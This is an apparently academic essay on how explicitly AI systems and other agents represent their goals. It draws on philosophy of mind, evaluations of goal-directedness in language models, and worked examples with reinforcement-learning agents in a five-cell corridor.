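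Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately to find out what a model could do. The blocks in their simulated world were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors and simulated how high its towers would be if it chose blocks with errors of that size. Then they asked it to build the tower. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build such towers while some of their actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts appeared. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

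The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when measuring the blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to close the gap.

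The ranking of the eight models is more informative than their scores, since newer models have replaced them all. The ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, and mostly held when the experimenters made a half-built tower collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so skill alone didn't determine the ranking. These results give some support to the view that behaviour can reveal a stable property of a system, at least in tasks with up to fifteen blocks.

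Each model had its goal written out in the prompt, yet the models still differed in how fully they used their skills to reach it, so goal-directedness is different from explicitness. Everitt and colleagues add that they measured only directedness towards this goal. A model might have taken few measurements because training had also taught it to be brief. They also could not always tell deliberate persistence from habit, because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same measurement.

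### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their counterexamples to MEG are variants of the mouse-and-cheese example. In one, there is no cheese, so moving at random pursues it as well as any other behaviour. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves.

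These cases seem less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If every option leads to equally good outcomes, the only model of a goal-directed mouse is one that chooses at random, and the formula gives zero. The stone has only one option, so it also gets zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the mouse without cheese scores zero, but object that every possible behaviour would then score the same. They are right, so an observer can't learn from this grid whether the mouse likes cheese, but she could test the mouse in a grid that has some.

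Their worry about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Further experiments can separate some of these, for example with a yellow block of wood, but one can always describe the goal in more detail. At some point, two descriptions fit the observed behaviour equally well. This makes it hard to say exactly which goal a system has, but there may still be a fact about whether "it wants cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour better than "it wants wood".

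They also imagine two mice whose choices depend on each other. One might walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing. The calculations soon become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. But a quantity can be objective and still too hard to compute, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

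Rajcic and Søgaard's last argument is against looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear classifiers and more flexible ones did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

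This conclusion is too strong. A network's weights completely determine how it sorts points. If the networks from the two tasks sorted points differently, their weights differed in a way the classifiers failed to detect. Running each network on examples from both tasks could have revealed the difference. If the networks sorted points alike, the classifiers had little to find. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifiers' own biases may explain the result. They also gave the classifiers only weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's probes used activations, and it is a stretch to call sorting points a goal. The experiment does show that a goal needn't have a recognisable signature in the raw weights, so an inspector can't expect to find one just by comparing many networks.

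Rajcic and Søgaard think Dennett's account already rules out objective measurement, since several interpretations of a system can predict its behaviour equally well. Dennett would presumably disagree. An observer chooses which goal to test and which outcomes to record, but once she has chosen, how well the goal predicts the system's behaviour doesn't depend on her.

### The lookup table and the planner

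The view faces a harder test when two systems behave alike for different reasons. For example, two robots might fetch cheese from a maze with 25 squares. The first follows a table that lists which way to go from each square, which an engineer filled in by working out the shortest routes. The second has a map with the cheese marked on it and works out a route itself. The robots make exactly the same moves from every starting square. But if someone then blocks a corridor, the first robot drives into the barrier, while the second marks the barrier on its map and goes round it.

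Before anyone blocked the corridor, the stance gave no reason to treat the robots differently, and they had the same MEG. But the first robot's table didn't change between the two tests, so whatever made that robot fail was there all along. The robots therefore seem to have differed in an important way that their behaviour hadn't revealed.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, makes a similar point with simulated, evolved organisms. Each had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and was controlled by a network of at most eight simple elements. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced organisms that never made a mistake. In six of the 13, the network contained feedback loops, while in the others signals only travelled forwards from the sensors to the motors. Albantakis compares one organism of each kind and argues that only the one with feedback is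 a unified entity, separate from its surroundings, and that goals could be meaningful only to such an entity. On this view, finding out whether a system has goals of its own would require studying its internal structure rather than its behaviour.

Anyone who rejects integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, can reject this argument's conclusion. The organisms were also equally successful without making identical moves. And Albantakis thinks these organisms are a long way from having goals of their own, so she doesn't claim that the one with feedback has an explicit goal. But her example shows that selecting for success can leave a system's internal structure largely undetermined, at least when the task is easy. In a harder version that required more memory, evolution favoured more integrated networks.

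Someone who attributes goals from behaviour can reply that the robots do behave differently over a wider range of situations. "It wants the cheese" predicts what the planner does in both the original maze and the blocked one, but it predicts what the robot with the table does only in the original. *Grokking the intentional stance* contains a version of this reply, in which we can require an intentional description to hold in new situations as well as observed ones. It adds that finding such a description takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. So someone who holds this view has good reason to examine how the robots work inside. Her findings will be evidence about their goals because they help her predict what the robots would do in new mazes.

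The reply has a limit, though. Suppose the maze has 12 corridors that can each be open or blocked, and the cheese and the robot can each be on any of 25 squares. There are 4,096 combinations of corridors, 25 places for the cheese and 25 for the robot, so a table with 2,560,000 entries covers every situation. An ordinary computer could easily store it. A robot that has this table and can see the whole maze will match the planner in every situation, so anyone who holds the view has to say that the robot wants the cheese just as much as the planner does.

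She can point out that somebody planned all those routes earlier, outside the robot. That seems fair, and it may be right to say that both robots want the cheese. However, to make them fetch olives instead, an engineer could change one entry in the robot with the planner, but would have to recalculate most of the table in the other. This difference between the robots is real, though no test in the maze would reveal it. The view can allow for it only by admitting that two systems can have the same goal in different ways.

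## The view that explicitness is a matter of how easily a goal can be used

The robot with the planner takes much less work to redirect than the robot with the table. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think roughly this kind of effort separates the explicit from the implicit. On their view, a system holds information explicitly to the extent that it can easily access and use that information. Because ease comes in degrees, explicitness does too, so they should not expect a sharp line. Most of them write about information in general, and their claims need some care when applied to goals.

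### Form or use

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued for this view in 1990, in a chapter called *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* He distinguished two approaches, the structural view and the process view, and Martínez and Ezquerro (1998) use the same names in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*. On the structural view, information is explicit because of the form in which a system stores it. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn hold a strong version, which requires a distinct physical symbol whose own structure encodes the content, much as the structure of a printed sentence does. Steiner (2005) sets out and criticises this version in *Mental Explicitness*. On the process view, the form matters only because of what it lets the system do. For Kirsh, explicitness depends on how fast a system can access the information or do something else with it.

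Kirsh warned against taking written language as the model for everything explicit. Printed words have a definite place on the page, keep their meaning when moved, and have a definite meaning, which anyone who knows the language grasps at once. Whatever represents things in a brain probably doesn't have all four properties. Kirsh therefore restated them as conditions on use, which Steiner summarises. The system must be able to separate its symbols easily, identify each one trivially, and read each one in *constant time*, which means that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of what the system works on. Reading the first number in a list takes constant time, for example, but adding up the whole list doesn't. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

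Even in written language, something can be explicit in form but hard to use. The numeral 5 and the expression "the fifth root of 3125" both stand for the same number. English speakers can read that number directly from the numeral but have to calculate it from the root. Kirsh (2003), in *Implicit and Explicit Representation*, also discusses the sentence "Police police police police police", which is grammatical and, in Kirsh's view, unambiguous. It means that police officers who are policed by other officers in turn police officers. If a meaning is explicit whenever the words and grammar determine it, this one is explicit. But few people can work it out, which is a reason to call it implicit. Kirsh concludes that our intuitions don't settle the matter, and he places representations on a continuum by how much computation it takes to interpret them.

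### Which question and which reader

A reader may be able to answer one question from a string of symbols at a glance and another only after some work. In binary, the number fourteen is 1110, and the final 0 shows that it is even. In base three it is 112, and the last digit alone doesn't show whether it is even or odd. The places in base three stand for ones, threes, nines, twenty-sevens and so on, which are all odd, so a number is even exactly when its digits add up to an even number. For fourteen, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The reader can't skip any digit, because raising or lowering a single digit by one would change the answer. To find out whether one million is even, a reader has to check only the last of its 20 digits in binary, but all 13 of its digits in base three.

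It is easier to tell whether a number is a multiple of three in base three than in binary. In base three, a number is a multiple of three exactly when its last digit is 0, whereas in binary every digit matters. Both notations specify the number completely, so neither contains more information. Asking which is more explicit makes sense only with respect to a particular property of the number.

How explicit a representation is also depends on the reader. Most people can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it, but someone who had practised the alphabet backwards might be equally quick at both. Kirsh accepts that memory and learned skills affect how explicit a representation is for a particular person. He adds that neural networks involve a trade-off between connections and time. A network with many connections into the region that holds some information can identify it all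 at once, while a network with few connections needs more processing afterwards. The same pattern of activity could therefore be more explicit for one network than for another.

The philosopher Andy Clark, who also defends the process view, would replace the single line from implicit to explicit with two dimensions, Steiner reports, one for how easily a system can use information and one for how many ways it can use it. This seems right for goals. The chess program that gives a bonus to positions where the queen is out early uses the bonus very easily, in a single addition. But it can't use the bonus in any other way, and can only weigh an early queen move against the loss of a knight by adding up two scores.

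### Moving the goal in a corridor

A small example shows what the view implies for goals. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 2, 3 or 4 and moves one cell left or right at a time. The episode ends when it reaches cell 1, which gives no reward, or cell 5, which gives a reward of 1. Each move of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9, so a reward that arrives on the third move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Then someone moves the reward to cell 1. Before the change, four agents all correctly went right, but they store their knowledge in different ways.

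The simplest agent has an *action table* that says "right" for cells 2, 3 and 4. All three entries have to become "left".

Another agent stores *action values*. For each move in each cell, it stores the discounted reward it will get if it makes that move and then acts as well as possible. It always makes the move with the higher value. When the reward is in cell 5, for instance, moving left from cell 4 is worth 0.81, because it takes the agent to cell 3, two moves from the reward. Moving left from cell 2 is worth nothing, because that move ends the episode.

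| Move | Value with the reward in cell 5 | Value with the reward in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Left from cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right from cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six numbers have to change. The other two stay the same because, wherever the reward is, those moves lead there in three steps.

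A third agent has a *world model*, which records where each move leads, and a separate list of the rewards for entering each cell. Two entries in the list have to change, from 1 to 0 for cell 5 and from 0 to 1 for cell 1. The agent then searches through possible sequences of moves and compares their values. Going left is worth 1 against 0.81 for going right in cell 2, 0.9 against 0.729 in cell 3, and 0.81 against 0 in cell 4. So the agent goes left in all three cells, although its world model has not changed.

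The last agent has the same list of rewards but doesn't search. It uses a *successor representation*, which psychologists have also looked for in people. For each move in each cell, the agent stores how many times it expects to enter every cell from then on, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. To score a move, it multiplies the expected visits to each cell by that cell's reward and adds up the results. Again, only two rewards have to change.

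Whether this is enough depends on how the agent behaved when it learned its predictions. Suppose it tried each single step in both directions but otherwise always moved right. It then predicts that after a left step from cell 3 it will be in cell 2 and walk back through 3 and 4 to 5. Its expected number of visits to cell 1 is zero, so a reward there adds nothing to the score of going left. These are its scores once the reward is in cell 1:

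- cell 2: left 1, right 0
- cell 3: left 0, right 0
- cell 4: left 0, right 0

The agent chooses correctly only in cell 2, where it can reach the new goal in one step. In cells 3 and 4, it has no reason to prefer either direction.

Now suppose the agent learned its predictions while moving left or right at random, with equal probability. Write h₂, h₃ and h₄ for the discounted number of visits to cell 1 that it expects when it is in cells 2, 3 and 4. Since it can enter cell 1 only once, these numbers satisfy

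h₂ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × h₃

h₃ = ½ × 0.9 × h₂ + ½ × 0.9 × h₄

h₄ = ½ × 0.9 × h₃

Putting the equations for h₂ and h₄ into the one for h₃ gives h₃ = 0.225 + 0.405 × h₃, so h₃ = 0.225 / 0.595 ≈ 0.378. It follows that h₂ ≈ 0.670 and h₄ ≈ 0.170. The scores with the reward in cell 1 are then:

- cell 2: left 1, right 0.9 × 0.378 ≈ 0.34
- cell 3: left 0.9 × 0.670 ≈ 0.60, right 0.9 × 0.170 ≈ 0.15
- cell 4: left 0.9 × 0.378 ≈ 0.34, right 0

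Left scores highest in all three cells, so the agent behaves exactly like the one that searches. But its scores are still those of an agent that wanders about, and this can make it choose badly. If the reward is 1 in cell 1 and 1.5 in cell 5, the best choice in cell 2 is to walk right to the far end, which is worth 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215. The agent with the world model finds this out. The agent with the successor representation gives going right a score of only 0.34 × (1 + 1.5) = 0.85, so it goes left for the reward of 1.

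The number of entries to change is a crude measure of effort. It makes the action table, with three changes, look slightly better than the action values, with four. The contrast is much clearer in a corridor of 100 cells, where someone would have to change 98 entries in the action table and all 196 action values, but still only two rewards. The count also leaves out the work of finding the new entries. Anyone who knows that the goal has moved can edit the list of rewards. To correct the action values, they also have to know the corridor's layout and the discount, and calculate the new values.

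The action table, however, is the fastest for choosing a move, because it takes a single lookup. The agent with the world model has to plan ahead, by up to 98 moves in the long corridor. As with the two notations for numbers, the action table makes explicit which way to go now, while the world model with its list of rewards makes explicit where the reward is. Anyone who says that a goal is explicit to the extent that a system can use it easily therefore has to say what the use is. That use can't only be choosing the next move, or a table of reflexes would be the most explicit goal there is. A better candidate is adjusting behavior when the goal or the circumstances change.

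If explicitness depends on how easily a goal can be used, the successor representation is an intermediate case. After the reward moves, an agent that uses this representation goes the right way in either one cell or three, depending on what it has practised. In both cases, the agent would pass a yes-or-no test for whether it stores and consults a goal.

### When an inspector does the reading

Barnett counts an objective as explicit if one could easily extract its content. This criterion also concerns ease of access, but for a researcher, whereas Kirsh's concerns ease of access for the system itself. A goal can be explicit by one criterion and implicit by the other.

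The action values for moving left from cell 2 and right from cell 4 are the rewards for entering cells 1 and 5, because those moves end the episode. An inspector who knows this can locate the goal from those two numbers, so by Barnett's criterion the goal is about as explicit as it could be. But if she swaps only those two numbers, the agent goes left from cell 2, as it should, while still preferring right in cell 3 (0.9 to 0.729) and now preferring left in cell 4 (0.81 to 0). An agent that starts in cell 3 or 4 will move back and forth between them forever. The agent therefore doesn't use the two numbers as information about where to end up, even though the inspector can.

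Encrypting the list of rewards would have the opposite effect. If the agent's planner has the key and can decrypt an entry in a few steps, the agent can use its goal about as easily as before. But an inspector without the key can't read the entries, so the goal is no longer explicit to her.

Both kinds of access matter, but for different purposes. To check an AI's goal, people need to be able to extract it, but to predict what the AI will do after its situation changes, they need to know what the AI itself can do with the goal.

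### What the structural view still has going for it

Steiner accepts much of the case against Fodor. Brains don't seem to keep each content in its own stable symbol, so he thinks it unwise to require such symbols for anything. But he rejects the process view, for several reasons that apply differently to goals than to other information.

His main complaint is that the view confuses what a system contains with what it can do. He thinks a theory of how quickly a mind can get at its representations may be interesting, but it isn't a theory of how those representations are present. The complaint is fair when applied to information in general. It has less force against the process view of goals, because a goal is explicit only if the system uses it as a goal, which depends partly on what the system can do. A well-organised list of rewards that no planner can read is no more an explicit goal than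 a mention of the queen in a chess program's help file.

Steiner also objects that the process view rules out modules, which are parts of the mind whose information is unavailable to other parts. Early stages of vision handle much information that a person can never think about, yet this information seems to be physically present in a distinct format, and it has effects. A defender of the process view can reply that the information is explicit for the next stage of vision but not for the person, which is awkward only if we want a single answer for the whole brain.

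He is more convincing when he distinguishes what a system can access from what it is accessing at the moment. A woman training for a marathon still has that goal while she is asleep, and she has it in mind while she compares running shoes. If we measure how easily she could use the goal, we may get the same answer both times and miss the difference. Similarly, a goal that a neural network could retrieve from its weights in one step might leave no trace in its activations until something prompts the network to retrieve it. Anyone who probed the activations before then would find nothing, and would be wrong to conclude that the network had no such goal.

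### Whether everything becomes explicit

Kirsh's abstract for the 1990 chapter describes computation as "a process of making explicit, information that was implicit". One objection is that if a system represents whatever it could compute, and the amount of computation needed only determines how explicitly, then it represents far too much. The rules of chess determine perfect play, so any program that contains the rules and can search would represent perfect play, though with a very low degree of explicitness. Similarly, a program that could read its own code might in principle work out that it tends to bring its queen out early, and it would then have had that goal explicitly all along, to some tiny degree. The word "explicit" would be nearly useless, because it would apply to almost any program and any tendency.

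Ease of access may show how explicit a goal is, but it doesn't distinguish a system's goals from other things the system can easily represent. The agent with the world model can work out how to reach cell 3 as easily as cell 1, but reaching cell 3 isn't one of its goals. To identify a system's goals, the process view must also require that the information guides the system's choices, as the two entries in the list of rewards do.

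Kirsh's 2003 entry answers the worry about how hard information can be to recover. He says that if it is so hard to recover that the system has no connections or procedures that can reliably use it, the system doesn't represent it at all, even implicitly. He gives the example of a vision module that calculates the three-dimensional shape of objects from two images. The calculation works only if shapes in the world change smoothly and continuously, so an engineer who wants to know how reliable the module is has to know how often they do. But if the module has no vocabulary for smoothness, it can't recover the assumption, and Kirsh concludes that it needn't represent this condition for its success.

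The same reply applies to Dennett's chess program. The program has no procedure that takes its own habits as input, so it doesn't represent the aim of getting its queen out, even to a tiny degree. The reply also applies to insects whose instincts serve purposes that no process in the insect could recover.

This limit on processing stops the slide, but it is hard to see how it could be sharp. A procedure can recover a goal in nine cases out of ten, or six, or two, and Kirsh doesn't say how low that rate can fall before the procedure is unreliable. The limit also depends on the system's resources. A program with a minute for each move may be unable to use something it could use with an hour, even though it stores the same information.

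Kirsh's continuum has another boundary at its explicit end, where constant time seems more promising because it has an exact mathematical definition, but that definition concerns how the number of steps grows as the problem grows. It distinguishes reading a number's last digit from adding up all its digits only because numbers can get longer and longer. The corridor has five cells, so a search that doesn't revisit cells takes at most a handful of steps, and everything the agents do there trivially takes constant time. Applied strictly to language, the requirement excludes too much. People generally need more time to read a longer sentence, so we would have to deny that most sentences say anything explicitly. Kirsh's later, looser wording also counts information as explicit if a process extracts it quickly and without substantial involvement of the rest of the system. That is more plausible,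 but "quickly" and "substantial" are as vague as "explicit".

Martínez and Ezquerro take an intermediate position that offers another way to stop the slide. They require some minimum of structure before asking how easily the system can use the information, but they still treat explicitness as a continuous dimension. They thought earlier accounts had lost touch with psychology, and they support their own with Annette Karmiloff-Smith's work on how children's knowledge develops and David Shanks and Mark St. John's review of research on human learning. Steiner thinks that Kirsh, too, considered some distinct physical presence necessary for explicitness, but not sufficient.

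Steiner proposes his own minimum condition, on which a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if and only if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence then has the function of carrying that content. The structure can be spread over many neurons and can share some of them with other structures. It can even share all of them, as long as it shares them with several different structures and remains distinguishable from each. Steiner excludes total overlap, where exactly the same units carry two contents at once. This happens in the connection weights of a neural network, each of which typically helps to store many things. He adds that such contents can still affect what the system does, even though they aren't explicit.

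In the corridor, the list of rewards meets this requirement because one of its entries, at least while the agent is reading it, has the function of carrying the information that cell 1 gives a reward. None of the action values has that function. The number for moving left from cell 2 happens to equal the reward, but its function is to represent how good the move is, and the other numbers blend the reward with distances and the discount. So Steiner's minimum would put the line between the action values and the successor representation, which is also where the number of necessary changes drops to two. It would count the agent that always moved right as having an explicit goal, even though the goal guides it properly in only one of three cells. That isn't a mistake, because the requirement concerns only whether the goal is there, and a scale of ease can then record how little the agent can do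 with it.

The corridor makes this look easier than it is, because its designer decided what every number is for. In a trained network, two patterns of activity might differ by only one neuron, or only slightly in timing. Steiner says that the right structure is the one that best mirrors or approximates the role of the content an interpreter has attributed to it, but he doesn't say how rough the approximation can be before no structure qualifies. So although his definition has a yes-or-no form, whether a particular network meets it can be a matter of degree.

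## The view that explicitness has several independent dimensions

A system may be able to use a goal easily in one way and not at all in another, so explicitness may not be a single scale on which we can compare any two goals. Clark, in *The Presence of a Symbol*, argues that we can't separate what a system stores from how it processes it, and his two dimensions of explicitness, ease of use and variety of uses, allow for such cases. Other researchers have distinguished further properties that people tend to lump together as "explicit". Their work suggests that which of two goals is more explicit may depend on which property one cares about.

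### In the system and for the system

Steiner points out that a representation in a system is not necessarily a representation for the system. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can reliably guess whether a shape there is a square or a circle. Steiner thinks the brain probably represents the shape explicitly, although the person knows about it only implicitly (he admits that the example is debatable). Whether the brain's representation is explicit depends on what is physically present in the brain, while whether the person's knowledge is explicit depends on such things as conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control. Similarly, a system could contain a distinct representation of a goal and use it to choose actions, while the part that produces speech has no access to it.

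Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, divide the content of a single representation into explicit and implicit parts. They hold that a system represents a distinction explicitly only if something in the representation varies with that distinction. For example, the angle of a bee's dance varies with the direction of the nectar, so the dance represents the direction explicitly. The dance is also about nectar, but no feature of the dance marks this, so that part of the content is only implicit.

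The same analysis works for a digital thermostat with a target of 20 degrees. The number is explicit, because the memory could have held 21 instead. But nothing in the memory marks the number as a temperature, as belonging to this room, or as something to bring about rather than a record of a past temperature. These facts are implicit in how the thermostat uses the number. A device that labelled some of its numbers "target" and others "forecast" would also make explicit which numbers it should bring about.

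Dienes and Perner describe a series of stages in the explicitness of knowledge. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for anyone to notice. The viewer may represent the meaning of the word but not the fact that it was on the screen. If asked to name milk products, she is more likely than usual to mention butter, yet she can't say which word she saw. At the next stage, she represents that the word in front of her is "butter", including when it appears and whether this is a fact. At the last stage, she also represents that she knows this because she sees it.

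For goals, the stages can occur out of order, so they don't form a single scale. A man who walks into the kitchen and forgets why he came knows that he had a goal but not what it was. In the usual order, he would have to know the content of the goal before he could know that he had one.

Dienes and Perner also use "implicit" in a narrower sense than in "implicit goal", because for them the implicit part always belongs to the content of some representation. Dennett's chess program has no representation about moving its queen early, so its tendency to do so isn't even implicit in this sense. Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) object that the theory leaves implicit knowledge with no effects of its own, because whenever knowledge affects behaviour, Dienes and Perner attribute the effect to a representation that is just explicit enough to produce it. This is a useful warning about goals, since it would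 have been a mistake to infer a minimally explicit goal from the program's early queen moves, even though anyone could observe them.

### Goals that combine

Abel and Ho consider how a goal combines with new knowledge and with other goals. A woman who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but she will lengthen them gradually. If she learns that stretching helps prevent injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho think this ability to combine with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, though they don't offer it as part of a strict definition of a goal.

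Combining goals is different from combining the behaviour that serves them. In their example, a rat could have the goal of reaching a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the big cheese is 240 centimetres straight ahead. The small ones are 120 centimetres ahead, the blue one 50 centimetres to the left and the pink one 50 to the right. The shortest route for either goal is two straight stretches of 130 centimetres. Now suppose the rat wants all three cheeses. If it averages the two routes, the detours cancel out and it walks 240 centimetres straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If it combines the goals first and then plans, it goes to the blue cheese, across to the pink one and on to the big one, which takes 130 + 100 + 130 = 360 centimetres.

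A rat that chose one of the two routes at random would still miss a small cheese. So a system that stores only its routes may follow each perfectly but have nothing it can usefully combine.

The form of a goal also matters, even when its meaning stays much the same. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The second is probably a better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

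A form that makes planning easy may be unable to express some goals. For example, an agent might put on a left sock and then a right one, each either red or blue, with the goal of making them match. Its designer tries to express this goal with a reward for each sock that depends only on that sock's colour. For two red socks to score higher than a red left sock and a blue right one, a red right sock must get a larger reward than a blue one. But for two blue socks to score higher than a blue left sock and a red right one, a blue right sock must get a larger reward than a red one. No rewards can meet both conditions.

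Abel and Ho discuss a theorem showing that rewards that depend only on the most recent state can't express every way of dividing policies into good and bad ones. Such rewards are popular partly because standard planning methods can compute with them efficiently. Richer ways of expressing goals can avoid this limitation but are often harder to compute with. One way of expressing a goal can therefore be better than another in one respect and worse in a different one.

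### Six traits of agency and a wider notion of a goal

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo lists six traits of goal-directed systems, each of which comes in degrees:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
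- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time off
- coherence: it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best
- flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congested roads. Most animals have self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence to varying degrees. Ngo regards the list as a starting point.

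These traits measure degrees of agency rather than explicitness. Planning and consequentialism are the most relevant to explicitness, because a system that compares plans by their outcomes needs some standard for judging them, even if that standard is spread across the system. Flexibility is evidence that a goal can combine with new facts. Coherence affects how much of the system's behaviour a single goal can govern. Scale hardly matters, since a person can have a fully explicit goal as small as finishing a crossword. A goal can also be explicit in a system without self-awareness, though such a system would have trouble reporting it. Ngo imagines an AI that is trained on third-person data and has a sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the AI itself.

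Ngo and colleagues count even implicitly learned representations as "internally-represented goals" if they play the same role as a reward model like PlaNet's. A network with no separate planner might represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. It would then have to distinguish the favoured outcomes from the rest, but not necessarily in a separate location.

One of their examples is InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which they take to suggest that it had learned a representation of obedience that applied across languages. This interpretation is plausible, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that the representation worked like a reward model. The network might have translated both languages into the same internal form and responded to that form by habit.

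On this wider notion, how separately a system stores a goal is one question, and what the goal does there is another.

### Five dimensions and how to test them

These distinctions suggest at least five ways one goal can be more explicit than another, though none of the researchers above proposes the full list.

*Separability* is the degree to which a system stores a goal separately from its knowledge of the world and its rules of action. One could test it by giving two copies of a system the same knowledge but different goals, and comparing their internals. Separability is high if the copies differ only in one component that contains nothing but the goal, and low if they differ throughout, as two tables of routes to different destinations would. The hand-written rules that some chess engines use to score positions are in between. They are all in one place, but a bonus for controlling the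 centre of the board combines the goal of winning with the knowledge that controlling the centre helps.

*Editability* is how far changing only the stored goal redirects a system's behaviour. It can be tested by replacing the goal and seeing how well the system pursues the new one. Editability is low if the behaviour doesn't change or becomes incoherent, middling if the system pursues the new goal in some situations and the old one in others, and high if it pursues the new goal as competently as it did the old.

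Separability does not guarantee editability. A delivery robot might store its destination in one place but read it only when it sets out, to plan its turns. Editing the destination halfway through the journey would then make no difference. A goal can also be editable without being separable. In an old mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and switches on the heating. The gap between the strip and the contact serves as both the target and the rule for switching, yet anyone can change the target by turning a screw.

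*Combinability* is how well a system can combine a goal with newly learned facts and with other goals to produce suitable new behaviour. One can test this by telling the system a relevant fact, or giving it a second goal, and seeing whether it behaves suitably without practice. Combinability is low if the system carries on as before, moderate if it can use some facts but not others, and high if it can use kinds of facts it has never needed for this goal.

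The language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* seems to be an intermediate case. It could see the whole maze, and so could see that there was no door, but it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, although some would have done so by chance. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed a key. The agent picked up that key in about two thirds of runs. Whatever attracted it to keys was therefore only partly sensitive to their being useless. The attraction wasn't strong, since the agent reached its goal in 98.9 per cent of runs in the maze without a door.

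*Scope* is the share of a system's behaviour that a goal governs. One could measure it by sampling the system's decisions and counting how many would have been different without the goal. Scope is low if the goal affects a few decisions in a hundred, middling if about half, and high if nearly all. The result depends on the sample, because a resolution about food governs many decisions in a supermarket and very few at a concert. Ngo and colleagues mean something more ambitious by "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, many tasks or unprecedented situations. A thermostat's target governs everything the thermostat does, but it isn't broadly scoped in that sense.

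Scope is the least obvious of the five dimensions, because a goal that matters only at breakfast can be as explicit then as any other goal. It belongs on the list because an explicit goal is one that a system uses in choosing what to do, and scope measures how many of the system's choices involve the goal.

*Reportability* is how far a system can state the goal it acts on. One way to test it is to ask the system for its goal, change the goal without telling the system, and ask again. One correct answer isn't enough to establish reportability, since the system might give that answer whatever it was doing. Reportability is low if the system gives no answer or its answer stays the same, middling if the answer reflects large changes but not small ones, and high if it reflects both.

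A woman who finds herself standing in front of the fridge may conclude that she must be hungry, just as an observer would. Dienes and Perner adopt the philosopher David Rosenthal's view that a mental state is conscious only if the person's thought about it doesn't come from a conscious inference. We could also require that reports about goals not come from conscious inference, but someone who only wants accurate answers has no reason to add that requirement.

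### Rankings that reverse

The table applies the dimensions to a digital thermostat, a chess engine that searches through moves and scores positions with hand-written rules, and a person keeping a resolution to stop eating meat.

| Dimension | Digital thermostat | Chess engine with search | Person keeping a resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | High: the target is one number in memory | Middle: the scoring rules mix aims with chess knowledge | Unknown, probably low or middle |
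| Editability | High: a new number is enough | High: with the scores reversed, it tries to lose | Middle: she can change her mind at once, but old shopping habits may persist |
| Combinability | Low: it can't use the fact that a window is open | Middle: it takes account of any position, but of nothing outside chess | High: she avoids a soup once she learns that it contains chicken stock |
| Scope | High: all of its switching | High: nearly all of its moves | Low: mostly meals and shopping |
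| Reportability | Middle: it displays the number, but not what the number is for | Low: it can print a score, but not its aim | High: she can say what she has resolved and why |

The entries for the person are the least certain. Nobody can directly change her resolution and leave everything else as it was, and an argument that persuaded her to give it up would probably change some of her beliefs too. Even so, no column is highest on every dimension. The thermostat does best on separability and the person on combinability, so neither has a straightforwardly more explicit goal.

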